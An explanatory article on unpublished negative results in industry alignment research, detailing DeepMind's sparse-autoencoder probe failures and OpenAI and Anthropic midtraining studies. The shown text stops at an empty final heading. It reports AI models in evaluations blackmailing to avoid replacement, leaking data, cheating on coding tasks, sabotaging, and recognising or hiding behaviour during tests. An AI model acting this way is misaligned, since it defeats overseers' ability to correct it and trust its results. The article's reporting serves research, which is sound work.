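# Negative results and the file-drawer problem in industry alignment research

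## What is the file-drawer problem, and what counts as a negative result in alignment research?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make capable AI systems behave as people intend, including in untested situations and when someone is deliberately trying to make them misbehave. It is the technical core of AI safety, a wider field that also includes company procedures, engineering standards and law. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws roughly this distinction. Much of the work happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Their researchers develop methods for training models to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring them in use and interpreting what happens inside them. These companies also sell the models and decide which of their researchers' results become public.

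The file-drawer problem is the distortion of the public record when studies with negative results stay unpublished. In 1959, the statistician Theodore Sterling observed that psychology journals mostly printed statistically significant results, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. He pointed out that researchers who never hear of a failed study may repeat it independently until one of them gets a significant result by luck and a journal prints it.

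The psychologist Robert Rosenthal named the problem twenty years later. *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case in which journals contain the 5% of studies that reached significance by chance, while the file drawers back at the lab contain the other 95%. If a hundred teams test a treatment that does nothing, about five of them will find an effect and publish it. Anyone who then searches the literature will find only those five favourable studies, even though no one has faked anything.

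Rosenthal could not count the hidden studies, so he calculated how many it would take to make a published finding statistically insignificant. Suppose *k* published studies have standardised test scores that sum to *S*. Adding *X* unpublished studies that average zero changes the combined score to *S*/√(*k* + *X*), which falls to the significance threshold of 1.645 when *X* = *S*²/2.706 − *k*. For ten studies with a score of 2 each, *X* is about 138. The formula assumes that the hidden studies average zero. If researchers filed them away because the results were disappointing, they probably average below zero, and fewer of them would be enough. The method also needs a comparable statistic from every study, and alignment papers, which use many different benchmarks, seldom report one.

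### How results disappear

Negative results probably disappear most often because nobody writes them up. A team tries something, sees no improvement and moves on to the next idea, without deciding to conceal anything. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, list the usual reasons: journals and conferences reject such papers, writing them takes time away from other work, and few people cite them.

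Withholding occurs when researchers want to release a finding and someone with authority over them blocks or delays it. In a company, that person might be a manager, a lawyer or a communications officer.

A result can also go unreported in a published paper, when the authors report the variants that worked and leave out the others. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found an unusually clear case of this in research that uses neural networks to solve the equations of fluid flow. They compared 76 papers whose authors claimed to beat standard numerical methods on speed or cost with 60 papers that used a technique widely known to be slower than those methods. In the first group, 80% of the papers mentioned relative efficiency in the abstract. In the second, 8% did, and only 12% mentioned it anywhere in the article. All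 of these papers were public, so nobody could have detected the problem by counting missing papers.

Why a study goes unpublished matters as well as how. Lishner (2021), in *Sorting the File Drawer*, classifies unpublished studies by whether the reason depended on the result and by whether the researcher or the journal's reviewers and editors made the choice. Nonpublication does less harm when the reason is unrelated to the result. A lab that kept every detail of its safeguards secret, whether they worked or not, would shrink the literature without biasing it. Lishner also allows that some nonpublication is beneficial, and an experiment ruined by a software bug is an obvious candidate. The scheme leaves out the employer, who in industry research can overrule the researcher before any editor sees the paper.

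### Three kinds of bad news

"Negative result" is a loose term in alignment research. It can mean bad news about a model, about a safety technique or about the experiment itself, and these three kinds of finding need separate names. The examples here are invented.

A *failed-method result* is a finding that a technique meant to make AI safer, or to help people understand it, did not work or did no better than a simpler one. For example, a team might train a second model to read a chatbot's reasoning and flag lies, then find that it catches no more of them than a list of suspicious phrases does.

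A *problem demonstration* is a finding that a model behaves badly or that a risk is real. For example, researchers might find that a model keeping a small company's accounts deletes the record of its own mistake in 12 out of 100 trials.

A *null hazard finding* is the result when testers look for a dangerous behaviour or ability in a model and don't find it. For example, a model might have 2,000 chances to sabotage the code it is reviewing and take none of them.

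The experiment in the accounting example succeeded even though the model did something alarming, because the researchers were looking for a problem and found one. Such papers attract attention, and the people who write them may be too ready to believe their own results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), written at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, makes this case. It compares research on "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. In that earlier work, devoted researchers recorded the apes' most impressive signs and neglected to count the rest, until one of them, Herbert Terrace, counted everything and published the negative results, after which funding for the field collapsed.

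Summerfield and colleagues found a similar reliance on anecdote and a shortage of control conditions in the scheming literature. In one often-repeated story, OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind. But a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also observed that most people in the field sincerely worry about powerful AI, and so may over-interpret signs of it. They were criticizing the methods used in 2025 and earlier, and did so because they took the risk seriously.

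Researchers and companies have less incentive to publish a failed method, because the researchers who built it hoped it would work, and so did the company that might have used it. A lab's willingness to publish alarming findings about its own models is therefore weak evidence about what is in its file drawer. The lab could release a dozen problem demonstrations a year, earn a deserved reputation for candour about risk, and never mention the monitoring tools and training schemes that its teams tried and dropped. Outsiders would then overestimate how well the remedies work, even if they understood the dangers accurately.

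When null hazard findings go unpublished, by contrast, models look more dangerous than they are. Even published ones are hard to interpret. If a model passes up all 2,000 chances at sabotage, and the trials are independent, a standard calculation (three divided by the number of trials) puts the true rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a system that reviewed code a million times a day could still commit about 1,500 acts of sabotage daily. Navaie describes alignment as an evidence-of-absence problem for similar reasons, and adds that a capable model might hide bad behaviour during a test. A null hazard finding therefore rarely settles much and makes a dull paper, though a company about to release the model will welcome it.

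### When has a method failed?

Experiments in machine learning, the field from which alignment research takes most of its habits, rarely produce results as clear as those of a drug trial. In a drug trial, the investigators in principle fix the compound, the dose, the patients and the measure of success before they begin, so at the end they can tell whether the drug beat the placebo.

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, define a negative result as a failure to reject the null hypothesis, which is usually that a proposed method does not perform significantly better than existing ones on a relevant set of problems. They distinguish new methods that never beat the competition from established methods that turn out worse than people believed, and judge that negative results about established methods are published more often. If this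 holds in alignment too, outsiders will mostly hear about failures of techniques that were already famous, because no audience is waiting to hear about an idea that one team tried and abandoned. For example, Google DeepMind's 2025 report described failures of sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for interpreting models.

Even this definition assumes that researchers fixed the method and the hypothesis in advance, which they often don't. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues, 2019) describes a practice called "grad student descent", a pun on gradient descent, the standard algorithm for training neural networks. Students vary the design by trial and error until the score improves, then come up with an explanation. If the fortieth version of a lie detector works, the team could count one success, or thirty-nine failures and one success. That choice changes the total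 number of studies, and without that total no one can calculate what share went unreported.

A method that fails may also just need more work. The team may have chosen poor settings, tested on the wrong problems or made a programming error. Karl and colleagues reply that this objection applies equally to good results, which may depend on one lucky setting or a convenient choice of dataset. They are right in principle, and careful experiments are the remedy in both cases. But researchers tend to stop adjusting a method when it works and carry on when it doesn't, so a failure remains provisional for much longer, and a team can put off writing it up indefinitely in good faith. A failure is also a bigger claim, because one good setting is enough to show that a technique works, while showing that it doesn't means ruling out a great many settings.

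Whether a result counts as negative also depends on the baseline, the simpler existing method against which researchers compare the new one. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 papers claiming an advantage over standard solvers had used a weak baseline, either by comparing a fast, rough answer with a slow, precise one or by picking an inefficient competitor. They reran ten of the results against stronger baselines, and the neural network did worse in seven. One solver that had been 12 times faster than the original baseline was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger one. They mostly picked highly cited papers on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the field, but the reruns show that changing only the baseline can easily reverse a result. The same can happen to a safety tool. A detector for harmful requests can look like an advance compared with no detector, and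 like a failure compared with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity.

Success is also difficult to measure in alignment research. Karl and colleagues contrast medicine, where a treatment succeeds if more patients recover sooner, with machine learning, where a higher benchmark score may help nobody in practice. A training method that halves the harmful answers on a test set may have made the model safer, or it may have taught the model to recognise that kind of question. Two honest researchers could therefore disagree about whether the same experiment produced a positive or a negative result.

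### What under-reporting would mean

Do industry labs report failed methods less often than successful ones, and is the gap larger than in academic research?

A lab under-reports failures if it reports a smaller share of its failed methods than of its successful ones. Readers can't calculate either share from the published record alone, because they don't know how many results went unreported. Suppose a lab has published 45 successes and 5 failures. If it actually had 50 of each, it reported 90% of its successes but only 10% of its failures, which is a severe bias. If it had 50 successes and only 6 failures, it reported 90% of its successes and 83% of its failures, which is hardly any bias.

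The second part matters because academic researchers also leave many negative results unpublished. In psychology, according to figures collected in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026), 96% of standard papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of registered reports, which journals accept before the results exist. An industry lab could therefore leave most of its failures unpublished and still be no more selective than a university department.

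There is little direct evidence on alignment papers. Navaie scored eight influential ones, including OpenAI's GPT-4 report and Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method for training models on written principles. All eight got zero out of two for full reporting. In a separate pilot, one paper in ten met a simpler test of complete reporting. Navaie chose the eight papers for illustration, and one person did most of the scoring. The rules gave the lower score whenever the evidence was unclear, so a zero may mean only that a paper did not mention any failures. The scores also do not separate companies from universities. Most of the eight papers came from labs, but a 2018 academic paper on robustness also got zero.

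## What did Google DeepMind report about sparse autoencoders?

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team announced it was cutting back research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a tool it had spent much of the previous year developing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had tried using SAEs for the practical safety task of detecting harmful requests, and a much simpler method had done better. This is probably the best-known report of a failed method that a frontier lab has published, though researchers still disagree about how much it proved.

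### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) in a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, which each layer then revises. In Gemma 2 9B, the openly available Google model that the team studied, each list has about 3,500 entries. A single entry is hard to interpret on its own because it often responds to several unrelated topics.

One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis. A model may represent far more concepts than an activation has entries by storing each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across all the entries. Each activation *x* would then be a sum *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + …, where each *f* is the direction of one concept and nearly all of the *a*s are zero for any given token.

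An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions from the activations alone. It is a small neural network with two parts. The encoder converts *x* into a much longer list *z* in which almost every entry is zero, and the decoder uses *z* to build *x̂*, a copy of the original. In the standard version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, which pushes the SAE to use few of them. λ sets how much reconstruction accuracy to give up for that sparsity. Each entry in *z* is a feature. An SAE for Gemma might have 131,000 features, with about a hundred active at once.

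Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn, so they work out what each feature means after training. They usually do this by giving a language model the passages that activate the feature most strongly and asking for a description. They can also set the feature to a high value while the model being studied generates text and see how the output changes.

Sparse autoencoders appealed to safety researchers mainly because they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal the model had learned by accident. Most detection methods require someone to choose a target in advance and collect labelled examples of it. Some researchers hoped for a complete inventory of a model's concepts, which auditors could search for signs of deception.

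Early results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were encouraging. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) recount in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers found features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small models. Labs later trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4. The Google DeepMind team designed improved versions and released a large public collection, Gemma Scope, so other researchers didn't have to train their own.

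Nobody had a list of the model's true concepts to check the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) against. Researchers mostly measured progress by how accurately an SAE rebuilt the model's activations and how few features it needed. An SAE could do well on both measures without finding the concepts the model uses.

### A test on harmful requests

Smith and colleagues judged SAEs on a downstream task that they could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious jobs, such as catching a deceptive model, then SAEs should already do something useful about as well as existing methods.

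The existing method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and treats a high total as a sign of, for example, harmful intent. Training sets the weights from labelled examples. A dense probe uses all 3,500 numbers in the activation. The team compared it with sparse probes, which apply the same calculation to one or a few SAE features, so that a person can look up what each feature seems to mean.

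The team expected the dense probe to do better on prompts like those in the training data, since training fits it directly to the labels, and the sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. If most of the harmful training examples happened to be short, for example, a dense probe might learn to rely on length and then miss a long harmful request. A probe restricted to a few features, perhaps for danger and violence, would have less opportunity to learn such accidental patterns, so it should generalise better.

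The team assembled 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation, mixing harmful requests from one public dataset with ordinary instructions from another. An out-of-distribution set of 3,850 prompts came from different sources. The team disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wordings meant to get around a model's safeguards, and saved some jailbreaks for the out-of-distribution test. It also made some harmless prompts look dangerous, for example by asking only how many words an alarming passage contained. The probes had to detect whether the user intended harm, regardless of whether the model would have complied.

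The team scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1. The dense probe got 1.0 on the training and validation sets and about 0.999 out of distribution, so it scored the harmless prompt higher in roughly one out-of-distribution pair in a thousand.

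The sparse probes did worse than the dense probe. The best single feature from the original SAEs could not fit the training data. Probes with 2 to 50 features became almost perfect on the validation set, but their performance fell more than the dense probe's on unfamiliar prompts, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted. The size of this difference is less clear. In the summary, the team wrote that a probe needed about 20 features to fit the training set and was distinctly worse out of distribution. In the detailed results, it wrote that five features were enough to close most of the gap and that a small gap generally remained.

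The team suspected that its training data had put the SAEs at a disadvantage. It had trained them on the chat model's activations on general text formatted to look like user prompts, so they had never processed the model's own conversations. The team trained new SAEs from scratch on conversations and finetuned the old ones on the same kind of data, and both approaches helped about equally. Finetuning closed about half the gap to the dense probe, and in some cases the best single feature came close to the probe's performance. The team then tried resetting some of the features to make room for new ones, and adding the harmful prompts themselves to the finetuning data. Neither made a clear difference. These attempts go a good way towards answering the common objection that the testers of a failed method gave up too soon.

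In another experiment, the team trained a probe on *x̂*, the SAE's copy of the activations, instead of on *x*, so the probe could use everything the SAE had preserved, with no limit on the number of features. With the original SAE, performance fell by less than 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 out of distribution. With a finetuned SAE, the out-of-distribution loss was still 0.039. If these figures are AUROC, like the team's other scores, the 0.048 loss means that the probe misranked about one pair in twenty instead of one in a thousand. Part of the problem was evidently that the SAE discarded information the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

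SAEs did prove useful for checking the data. When the team looked at which features best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, it noticed one that seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The team removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. It acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, because the dense probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

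### Why the team changed direction

Smith and colleagues called these results disheartening but said the results alone would not have made them change course. Other studies had found that SAEs did worse than simpler methods at removing dangerous knowledge from a model and at steering its output. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

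Researchers had also found defects in the features themselves. One is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for cities might fail to respond to Paris because a separate Paris feature responds instead. The successes were mostly in narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for searching text. The team argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives.

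This evidence was not fully independent. Two members of the DeepMind team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote one of the parallel studies, a large comparison of SAE probes with ordinary ones. A third, Arthur Conmy, co-wrote the study on removing dangerous knowledge. The overlap doesn't make those results wrong, but the same small group produced much of the negative evidence.

The team thought that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field had probably over-invested in them. It still expected them to remain useful for exploring a model's behaviour, and said it might return to them if someone solved their main problems. In the meantime, it planned to study other topics, including models trained to deceive.

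The team also said it was surprisingly hard to judge how much to learn from a success or failure of this kind. A single failure may mean only that the task was a bad fit, and a success may be cherry-picked. The team did not know why the sparse probes had performed worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have difficulty. Or the SAEs may have missed the relevant concepts or learned them badly, which better training might fix. They may also represent accidental patterns, such as the question marks, as readily as meaningful ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly right.

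### What could the test have shown?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. Marks argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, probes on a few of its features might generalise no better than dense probes. In Marks's view, the experiment tested the broader hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. If that hypothesis is false, it is a problem for interpretability in general. Marks also saw no strong reason to have expected interpretability to help with this task.

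Marks preferred tests in which a person uses their understanding of the features. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues had taken a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when guessing people's professions from their biographies. They found and removed the gender-related features without needing any examples labelled by gender. But Marks conceded that deleting gendered words from the biographies had since turned out to work well too.

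A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision was based on all the evidence together, and that colleagues disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved. The team member also argued that detecting harmful intent matters for safety, so if a probe that takes little compute can do it and an SAE can't, that counts against SAEs, whether the cause is a poor SAE or the absence of any such concept in the model. The team member wrote that a close second place would have been acceptable, but that there was a major gap. This is hard to reconcile with the small gap in the detailed results for probes with five or more features.

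Marks's objection is a good one when applied to the sparse probes, but it is much weaker when applied to the reconstruction experiment, where the probe could use any number of features and still did worse. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction is a reason to think less of SAEs in particular.

The task also left almost no room for an SAE to beat the dense probe, which already scored 0.999. Showing that SAEs were better would have required a task on which ordinary probes made more mistakes. SAEs could still have met the team's own standard, because the team had said that coming close to the dense probe would be encouraging if the SAE worked in a different way.

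### Harder tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the large comparison that Rajamanoharan and Nanda helped to write, did include such tasks. It came out shortly before the DeepMind report and was later published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no classification problems, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. To give SAEs a better chance, they made the problems harder in four ways: they cut the training data, made one answer much rarer than the other, corrupted some labels, or tested the probes on a different kind of text.

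For the first two, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner who tries several methods, picks whichever does best on validation data and then uses it on new examples. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would improve the results. Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 problems, and average performance fell slightly. In the harder conditions, SAE probes were picked more often, for up to 40 problems, but still didn't improve performance overall. With corrupted labels or unfamiliar text, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear probe. The SAE probes again showed no advantage, and they often generalised worse on the eight problems with unfamiliar text.

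A few months earlier, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels had reported more positive results after a two-week research sprint. In their post, *SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!*, SAE probes beat the alternatives in 27% of comparisons, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. They recommended the probes as a useful addition to the toolkit, but later added a correction at the top of the post to say that their results had become substantially more negative.

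They explained the change in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. SAEs had repeatedly looked promising until they built a stronger baseline. For example, letting SAE probes combine information from a whole text instead of just the last token raised the share of problems on which SAEs outperformed the baseline from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they let the baseline do the same, the share fell to 8.7%. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had really wanted SAEs to win. If they had stopped after the sprint, another modest positive result would have entered the literature.

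One reader objected that the team had tested every problem at the same layer of the model. The reader argued that this could put SAEs at a disadvantage, because an ordinary probe can combine many weak clues when the concept it needs isn't clearly represented at that layer. The team agreed that this might favour ordinary probes somewhat, but predicted that it would make little difference.

Kantamneni and colleagues also remarked that there were surprisingly few negative results about SAEs on downstream tasks, and they knew of only two. A simpler explanation than selective reporting is that few researchers had carefully compared SAEs with another method on a practical task. Most had been evaluating them by reconstruction error and similar measures. The scarcity of published failures is therefore compatible with either heavy selective reporting or none.

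### Did the usual measures mean anything?

In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues, working mainly at Russian universities and institutes, cast doubt on the measures themselves. They began with artificial data, so they knew which features an SAE should find. They invented 3,200 features and produced lists of 100 numbers, with each list combining about 20 features. They then trained four kinds of SAE to recover the features, giving each SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity.

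In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four SAEs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally consider respectable. But three found only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features per input, found 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found nearly all of them and the other three found almost none.

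They then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true features, and compared ordinary SAEs with versions that they had partly fixed at random values. If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has learned something meaningful, the partly random versions should do much worse. Mostly they didn't:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
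| How well a language model's descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from very few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The strongest of these partly random versions still had a lot of room to learn. Each feature's direction began at random but could move by up to about 37 degrees during training, and with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, reconstruction dropped to 0.58 and the scores for changing facts dropped to about 0.6, although the SAE could still detect concepts about as well as a fully trained one. They described their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. It still weakens earlier reports of progress, because many of them relied on measures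 that an SAE can do well on without finding the right features.

### From reverse-engineering to practical tasks

In December 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it had given up its ambition to almost completely reverse-engineer language models. It had turned to what it called pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, try the simplest methods first and generally look for signs of progress within a few weeks. The team judged that it had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by pursuing better reconstruction and sparsity instead of testing SAEs on tasks.

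Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in some of the company's safety tests, but it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with that recognition and subtracted it, and the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did not improve on this simple technique, although researchers had hoped, among other things, that SAEs would find cleaner directions for concepts.

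Some researchers objected that a focus on short-term tasks would discourage the curiosity that leads to scientific breakthroughs. Another researcher, a longtime sceptic of this kind of interpretability, thanked the team for explaining why it had changed direction, because most people do so quietly.

SAE research has continued, including at Google DeepMind. Gemma Scope 2, a second collection of SAEs, came out in 2025. Its lead author, Callum McDougall, also co-wrote the March report. For *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), researchers trained small models to have odd habits and tested whether interpretability methods, including Gemma Scope 2, could detect those habits. They left SAEs out of their main results because the features were so noisy on prompts unrelated to the habit that little useful signal remained.

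Other researchers have challenged the negative findings. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, returned to a benchmark on which SAEs had been poor at steering a model towards a chosen topic. They selected features using labelled data, in this case Stack Exchange posts that users had tagged by topic, and adjusted the steering strength for each feature. SAEs then did nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, though still not as well as asking the model to write about the topic. The earlier results had therefore been poor partly because the wrong features were selected. But this method depends on labelled data, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they didn't need any.

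*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that linear probes can also fail badly out of distribution when a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and argues for improving sparse methods instead of abandoning them. The linear probe's near-perfect score on harmful intent may therefore not carry over to other tasks. Researchers are still finding faults in SAEs and testing modified designs, as in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026).

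By late 2026, practical advice had nevertheless moved close to the DeepMind team's position. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and recommended starting with a well-tuned supervised probe when researchers already know what they want to detect. For controlling a model's output, they advised trying simple directions in the activations before using an SAE. In one benchmark that tested steering a model to answer in a chosen language, the simpler approach scored 84.5 and SAEs scored 42.3, although the two used different layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues saw a stronger case for SAEs when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, or want one set of features to reuse for many questions.

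### How the team published its failure

The DeepMind team posted its negative results online as a set of informal notes, which it called snippets, explaining that it hadn't considered them a good fit for a paper. The text still contained at least two "TODO" reminders. By using this format, the team avoided months of work and could publish a result that it couldn't fully explain. The drawback for readers is that the team gave exact figures for the dense probe but described the sparse probes' results mainly through graphs and general remarks, which is one reason the size of the gap is uncertain.

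The Google DeepMind team had already published smaller negative results in the same format. In a 2024 progress update, it shared early experiments, replications and negative results that did not yet meet its bar for a paper, and asked readers to treat them like ideas from a colleague at a lab meeting. For example, the team had tried a technique that Anthropic proposed for dealing with features that never become active, and found it less effective than the existing one. At the time, one of the team's two main goals was to apply SAEs to larger models.

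The DeepMind researchers had helped popularize SAEs, so their reputations were at stake and readers had good reason to take their doubts seriously. SAEs were also already well known, so the researchers had an audience.

Google had little to lose by publishing these results, although Google DeepMind was reportedly tightening its rules on publication at around that time. The results concerned a research tool, not a product, and did not suggest that Gemini, the company's main AI model, was unsafe. They also included the welcome news that a linear probe, which takes little compute, might be good enough to monitor models for harmful requests. A lab would have much stronger reasons to hesitate to publish if the failed method were a safeguard its customers relied on.

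## Which other failed safety methods have labs made public?

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published results on methods that failed, mostly research techniques that no customer relied on. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI reported on an attempt to improve a model's behaviour by training it on documents about well-behaved AIs.

### Training on documents about good AIs

Language models learn from internet text, including science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers about how an AI might deceive its developers. Some researchers worry that a model trained on this text will act like the AIs it describes, an effect they call self-fulfilling misalignment. If they are right, adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the training data should reduce the effect.

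Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. About 1% of one model's training text was synthetic news articles, papers and stories in which an AI could have done something harmful, such as resisting shutdown, but chose not to. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with a good and a bad option. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model trained on examples of good behavior chose it 9% of the time. A third model, trained on documents in which AIs did the harmful thing, chose it 51% of the time.

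The researchers had generated the documents from those same scenarios, so they also tested the models on 1,503 questions that had no matching documents. On these, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. The benefit also survived a standard round of later training, though scores on general ability tests were 2–4 percentage points lower. Most of the benefit remained when they added the documents only during midtraining, the stage between general pretraining and later training for reasoning and behaviour. A company could therefore try the method without training a new model from scratch. But Tice and colleagues acknowledged that their models were too small for realistic tests involving long tasks and tools. They also didn't use reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning, as frontier labs now do.

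In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Tomek Korbak and colleagues filled both gaps. They made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs (about 340 million tokens), the second on 230,000 documents about bad AIs, and the third on neither. They then gave all three the same reasoning training, which included reinforcement learning on math and coding problems. They left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide or exaggerate the effect of the documents.

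On the original multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked as expected, with the good documents best and the bad documents worst. The differences were smaller than in the earlier study, perhaps partly because all three models scored much higher and had less room to improve. They were smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The team then ran seven chat tests that were more realistic. One used real ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, that tended to draw deceptive replies. On five of the seven tests, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same. The model trained on good documents did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the model trained on bad documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In the last set of tests, the models worked as agents on tasks that gave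 them chances to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

Oddly, both sets of documents seemed to help in the chat tests. The two models trained on them matched or beat the third model on every test. The OpenAI team suggested that the documents might make alignment more salient to the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. The experiment can't confirm this because the third model received no extra documents. A fourth run with 340 million tokens on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would have tested whether the subject mattered. The team had no good explanation for why the bad documents sometimes led to better behaviour than the good ones. It suggested that the documents might make alignment failures more salient, so that the model later learns good behaviour more easily. Some of the differences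 may also be due to chance, since there was only one run of each kind.

The team called its results preliminary. It had tried only one type of document, and 340 million tokens may have been too few. Adding the documents earlier, during pretraining, might have had a more lasting effect. The team also hadn't checked whether the documents made the models better at recognising tests, which could improve their scores without improving their behaviour. It was still enthusiastic about other versions of the method. Kyle O'Brien, one of Tice's co-authors, discussed the work with the team or commented on drafts.

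### Does Anthropic's success contradict OpenAI's failure?

Two months later, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reported that a related method had worked very well. The researchers midtrained a model on documents that discussed a model spec (a developer's written description of how its model should behave) and explained the reasons behind it. They then finetuned the model on examples of good behaviour.

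To illustrate the idea, the researchers trained one model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. They then finetuned both models on identical conversations about cheese. The documents changed what each model learned from those conversations. The first model came to prefer cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

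In a more serious test, Li and colleagues had models act as a company's email agent. Each model learned that it might be replaced and could prevent this by, for example, leaking company data. The combined method cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one open model and from 54% to 7% in another. Finetuning on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, cut the rates to 48% and 14%.

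These results are mostly compatible with OpenAI's. When Li and colleagues used the documents or the finetuning alone, neither came close to the effect of using both, and OpenAI had deliberately tested documents without any alignment training afterwards. Li and colleagues also found that the model trained without the documents caught up when given enough finetuning examples. They warned that their method might therefore add little after heavy reasoning training, although by then both models were making too few mistakes for the test to show a difference between them.

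Another Anthropic study from the same month is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about AIs that behave admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which states the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. The stories were not about blackmail, and the researchers followed this training with only a small amount of general chat training. A large enough set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% of trials to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

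The reinforcement learning in that experiment, however, rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Blackmail was also the only chat test on which OpenAI's good documents had outperformed the bad ones, and both labs took the scenario from the same earlier study. The two labs' findings therefore agree on blackmail but differ on how far the effect spreads. Anthropic also saw improvements on a broader automated assessment, while OpenAI saw no consistent advantage for the good documents outside the multiple-choice questions. To find out why, someone would have to put both sets of documents through the same training and tests.

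### A failed method that reached customers

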